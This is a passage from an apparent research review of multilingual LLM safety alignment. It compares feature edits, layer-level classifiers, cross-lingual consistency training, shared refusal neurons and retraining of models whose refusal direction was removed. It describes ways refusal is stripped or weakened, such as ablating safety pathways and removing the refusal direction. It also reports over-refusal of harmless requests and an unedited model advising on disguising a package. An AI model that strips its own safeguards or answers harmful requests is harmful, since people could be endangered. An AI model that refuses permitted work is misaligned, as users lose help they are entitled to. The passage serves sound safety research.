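| Gemma, Vietnamese | Swap in Chinese features | 0.223 | 9.7% → 7.9% | −5 points | 90% |
| Qwen, Vietnamese | Swap in Chinese features | 0.809 | 19.6% → 15.6% | −61 points | 64% |

In the last row, Qwen was asked in Vietnamese how to disguise the contents of a package. The unedited model gave advice in Vietnamese, and the edited model refused in Chinese.

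Edits with high similarity scores did more damage to language and fluency, so the score seems useful as a warning. But there are only eight edits, and the score compares different features in different rows. For the Vietnamese questions, it compares Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, while for the others it compares safety features with language features.

In Vietnamese, removing features that predict harmless answers and inserting features that predict harmful ones should have made harmful answers more common, but they became less common in all three models. The judges counted incoherent answers as safe, which may explain some of the drop in Qwen but can't explain the drop in Llama, where 98 percent of the answers were fully fluent. Removing or inserting a feature evidently doesn't always change the answers in the direction its label implies.

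A test on a second set of harmful requests, MultiJail, gives a cleaner comparison because it applies one kind of edit to one model in four languages. Removing Llama's harm features lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 7 points in each language. The share of answers in the correct language fell by 4 points in English (entanglement 0.18), 11 in Arabic (0.33), 23 in Chinese (0.41) and 20 in Vietnamese (0.47). The drop in English may be small partly for a reason unrelated to entanglement. If a damaged model tends to fall back on English, it will still answer English requests in the correct language.

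Upadhyaya and Sikdar then repeated the Vietnamese edit in Qwen with safety features that were almost perpendicular to the language features. The answers stayed in Vietnamese, with a change of only about 1 point, but the rate of harmful answers fell by 12.4 percent of its original value instead of 20.4 percent. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and language.

I would put more weight on the fact that about 60 percent of the safety gain survived with hardly any damage to the language. 

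The rest of the gap could be due to chance if each rate comes from the 1,500 questions reserved for these edits. Garbled answers may also have inflated the larger gain, since more than a third of the answers after that edit were not fully fluent.

### What damage to the output language shows

Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers. It refuses if the first is above 6, and it responds in Hindi if the second is positive and in English otherwise. A harmful Hindi request is represented as (4, 3), so the model complies in Hindi. An edit that adds (4, −5) changes the representation to (8, −2), and the model refuses in English. The edit changed the output language unnecessarily, since refusal depends only on the first number.

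Language damage from a safety edit therefore shows that the edited directions also affect language, but not that refusal normally depends on language. Testing whether refusal depends on language requires the reverse edit, such as removing the language vector and measuring refusal. In the example, adding (0, −5) would switch the answer to English without changing the decision to comply. Upadhyaya and Sikdar edited only safety features, so their results are evidence about whether safety and language can be separated, but not about whether safety behaviour uses language.

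### Safety training at the layer organised by meaning

Yang and colleagues designed LASA to train safety where language matters least. It has three steps:

1. Find the semantic bottleneck, the layer most strongly organised by meaning.
2. Freeze the model and train a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the hidden state at that layer.
3. Train the model to answer with the classifier's verdict available. If the classifier detects harm, the model receives a written sentence saying that it should refuse in the user's language.

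The safety data were only in English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. The middle row shows results for KTO, the training method used in LASA's third step, without the classifier.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, ten languages | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B, ten languages | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili |
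|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.7 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 |
| KTO alone | 4.4 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| LASA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 |

In Llama, ordinary training in three languages accounts for most of the average improvement. The classifier matters much more for Swahili in Qwen. On MultiJail alone, the other training methods left Qwen's Swahili rate at around 50 percent, while LASA reduced it to 13 percent.

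The choice of layer matters too. When Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to Llama's final layer, the average rate was 8.0 percent, worse than with no classifier. They tried only four layers besides the bottleneck, two near the input and two near the output, so other middle layers might work as well.

So the classifier and the layer both contribute. A classifier trained on three languages has to recognise harm in the others, which it does better in the middle of the network. The model then receives the classifier's output as a plain instruction, which bypasses whatever normally connects recognised harm to refusal. The calibrated correction by Aziz and colleagues bypasses that connection in a similar way. Both results are possible even if the middle layer contains language information, as it does in Llama.

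The classifier still depends on how well the model understands the language. In the Qwen2.5 series, its accuracy on Swahili rose with the model's score on general knowledge questions in Swahili, then levelled off. Requests written partly in emoji show a similar limit. LASA cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 29 to 3 percent when the emoji stood fairly directly for the harmful words. The rate fell from 33 to 11 percent when the model had to infer the meaning in several steps, while ORPO, another training method, reached 4 percent on those requests.

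### Training translations to agree

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, tried to make models' representations of a request more similar across languages. They used DPO, a standard training method, to train models on preferred and rejected answers in English. At the same time, they gave the models each request in nine other languages, without answers, and added a penalty when the representations of the ten versions differed.

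To compute the penalty, they take the hidden state h at the last token of each version, apply a learned linear map Wh + b, and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the vectors extend along different directions. The penalty for one request is

L = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences. For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With τ = 1, the penalty falls from 0.69 when the vectors are perpendicular to 0.22 when they are identical.

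This had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B, as the percentages of safe answers show:

| | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 |
| English training alone | 99.4 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 66.4 |
| With the penalty | 99.4 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

On MultiJail, the method also reduced the average rate of unsafe answers in five languages not used in training from 8.1 to 0.5 percent. Training on English alone reduced it to 3.6 percent.

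There is reason for some caution about the exact rates. The unmodified Qwen gave safe answers to only 6 percent of the Swahili requests in the table, but on MultiJail, Bu and colleagues found unsafe answers to just 31 percent, and Yang and colleagues found 56 percent for the same model. For Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports that verdicts agreed on 99.9 percent of requests for an average pair of languages. But the safety rates it reports differ by an average of 1.5 points between languages, so agreement on a common set of requests could be at most about 98.5 percent.

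It is also unclear how much the penalty merges the hidden states, because the map W can learn to ignore the directions that encode language and leave them intact in the model. In the extreme case, W could shrink to zero. Every request in every language would then map to the same vector b, and the penalty would reach its minimum without any change to the model. The safety gains show that training did more than this, but language information may remain in the hidden states even when the penalty is low.

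Bu and colleagues got the safest models by applying the penalty at the last layers, whereas LASA worked worst there. The two results are compatible because the methods use the layer differently. LASA reads a layer of a frozen model, so it needs one that already represents harmful content similarly across languages. The consistency penalty changes the model itself, and when applied at the last layer it can affect all the computation before the answer begins.

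Applying the penalty that late lowered Qwen's average score on multilingual knowledge questions from 55.2 to 52.7 percent, and applying it at the middle-to-late layers gave better scores. Gemma's average rose from 49.3 to 54.6 percent. These tests are multiple-choice, so they would not show whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests or to answer Swahili requests in English.

### Components shared between languages

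Refusal in different languages might also depend on the same parts of the network. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looked for neurons that affect refusal in both English and another language. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the search to connections between such neurons in neighbouring layers. They kept a connection if the two neurons tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changed the second.

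To test these pathways, the researchers set the neurons in them to their average activity on harmless requests. On a translated set of harmful requests, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 31 to 60 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 33 to 83 percent. Changing only the pathways shared with English raised the rates to 53 and 92 percent, while changing random pathways had little effect. These results are good evidence that refusal in the other languages uses components that also support refusal in English.

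Miao and colleagues then trained only the English pathways, less than 1 percent of each model's weights, on translated safety data. The unsafe answers on MultiJail fell as follows:

| | Unmodified | Random pathways trained | English safety pathways trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The choice of pathways clearly matters in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama, training randomly chosen pathways produced about 85 percent of the improvement. The figures for Qwen are less certain because another table in the paper gives the unmodified model's rate as 15.2 percent. Safety also improved in languages the researchers left out of training. In Gemma, the average rate for five such languages fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent.

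A neuron that supports refusal in every language can still affect which language the model writes in, so finding shared neurons does not show that safety and language can be separated. The main experiments did not measure the output language.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) relies more directly on safety and language being separable. Its method calculates, without training, a small change to the weights that moves the activations of harmful requests in low-resource languages towards those typical of harmful English requests. A constraint protects harmless requests. Upadhyaya and Sikdar object that such an edit would be expected to damage the output language wherever safety and language are highly entangled. Their results make this plausible, but they did not test the method.

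### Removing refusal and training it back

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with public versions of Llama from which other people had removed the refusal direction. They trained these models to refuse again, using their RefusEU dataset, which covers twelve European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over six high-resource languages and six with fewer resources:

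| | Llama 8B, high / low | Llama 70B, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed | 59.8 / 59.0 | 67.2 / 68.7 |
| Trained on all twelve languages | 1.1 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Trained on English only | 1.8 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 9.1 |
| Trained on all except English | 1.4 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.9 |

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' table, training on all twelve languages gave the lowest rates only in the larger model, although they write that it did so in both. In the smaller model, it gave the highest overall rate of the four mixtures they tried. The twelve-language set also had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of quantity.

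English-only training seems to work better in the smaller model than in the larger one only if the language of the answers is ignored. In the smaller model, the share of answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model still almost always answered in the right language, but it gave harmful answers to 20 percent of the Slovenian requests and 14 percent of the Slovak ones.

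The smaller model had apparently learned to refuse and to write in English together. This need not reflect any overlap in its original representations, because every preferred answer in the training data was both a refusal and in English. Removing the refusal direction from the 70B model also left its output language unchanged, which is some of the clearest evidence that a model can lose refusal without losing the ability to respond in the right language.

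Model size may help in other cases too. When Faruna added an English refusal direction to Llama-3.1-70B, a manual check found that 92 percent of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84 percent of those in Igala, another Nigerian language, were genuine. In the smaller models, most apparent refusals were not genuine.

### Matched harmless requests

A model that refuses every request in Swahili would look safe in most of these tests. To address this, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, build harmful and harmless requests from the same template. They replace the harmful words in a request with labelled gaps, translate the rest, and fill the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. The two versions share their language and most of their wording, so a model can't tell them apart by surface form alone.

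Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on such data in 44 languages. Safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those within it. In Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe answers on their multilingual version of HarmBench fell from 15.9 to 2.0 percent, while refusals of the matched harmless requests rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 percent. In Olmo-3-7B, unsafe answers fell from 21.5 to 2.9 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent. Llama's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84.0 to 68.5 percent, which they attribute partly to the general instruction data they mixed in.

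Some of the additional refusals may have been reasonable. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels they checked, but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones.
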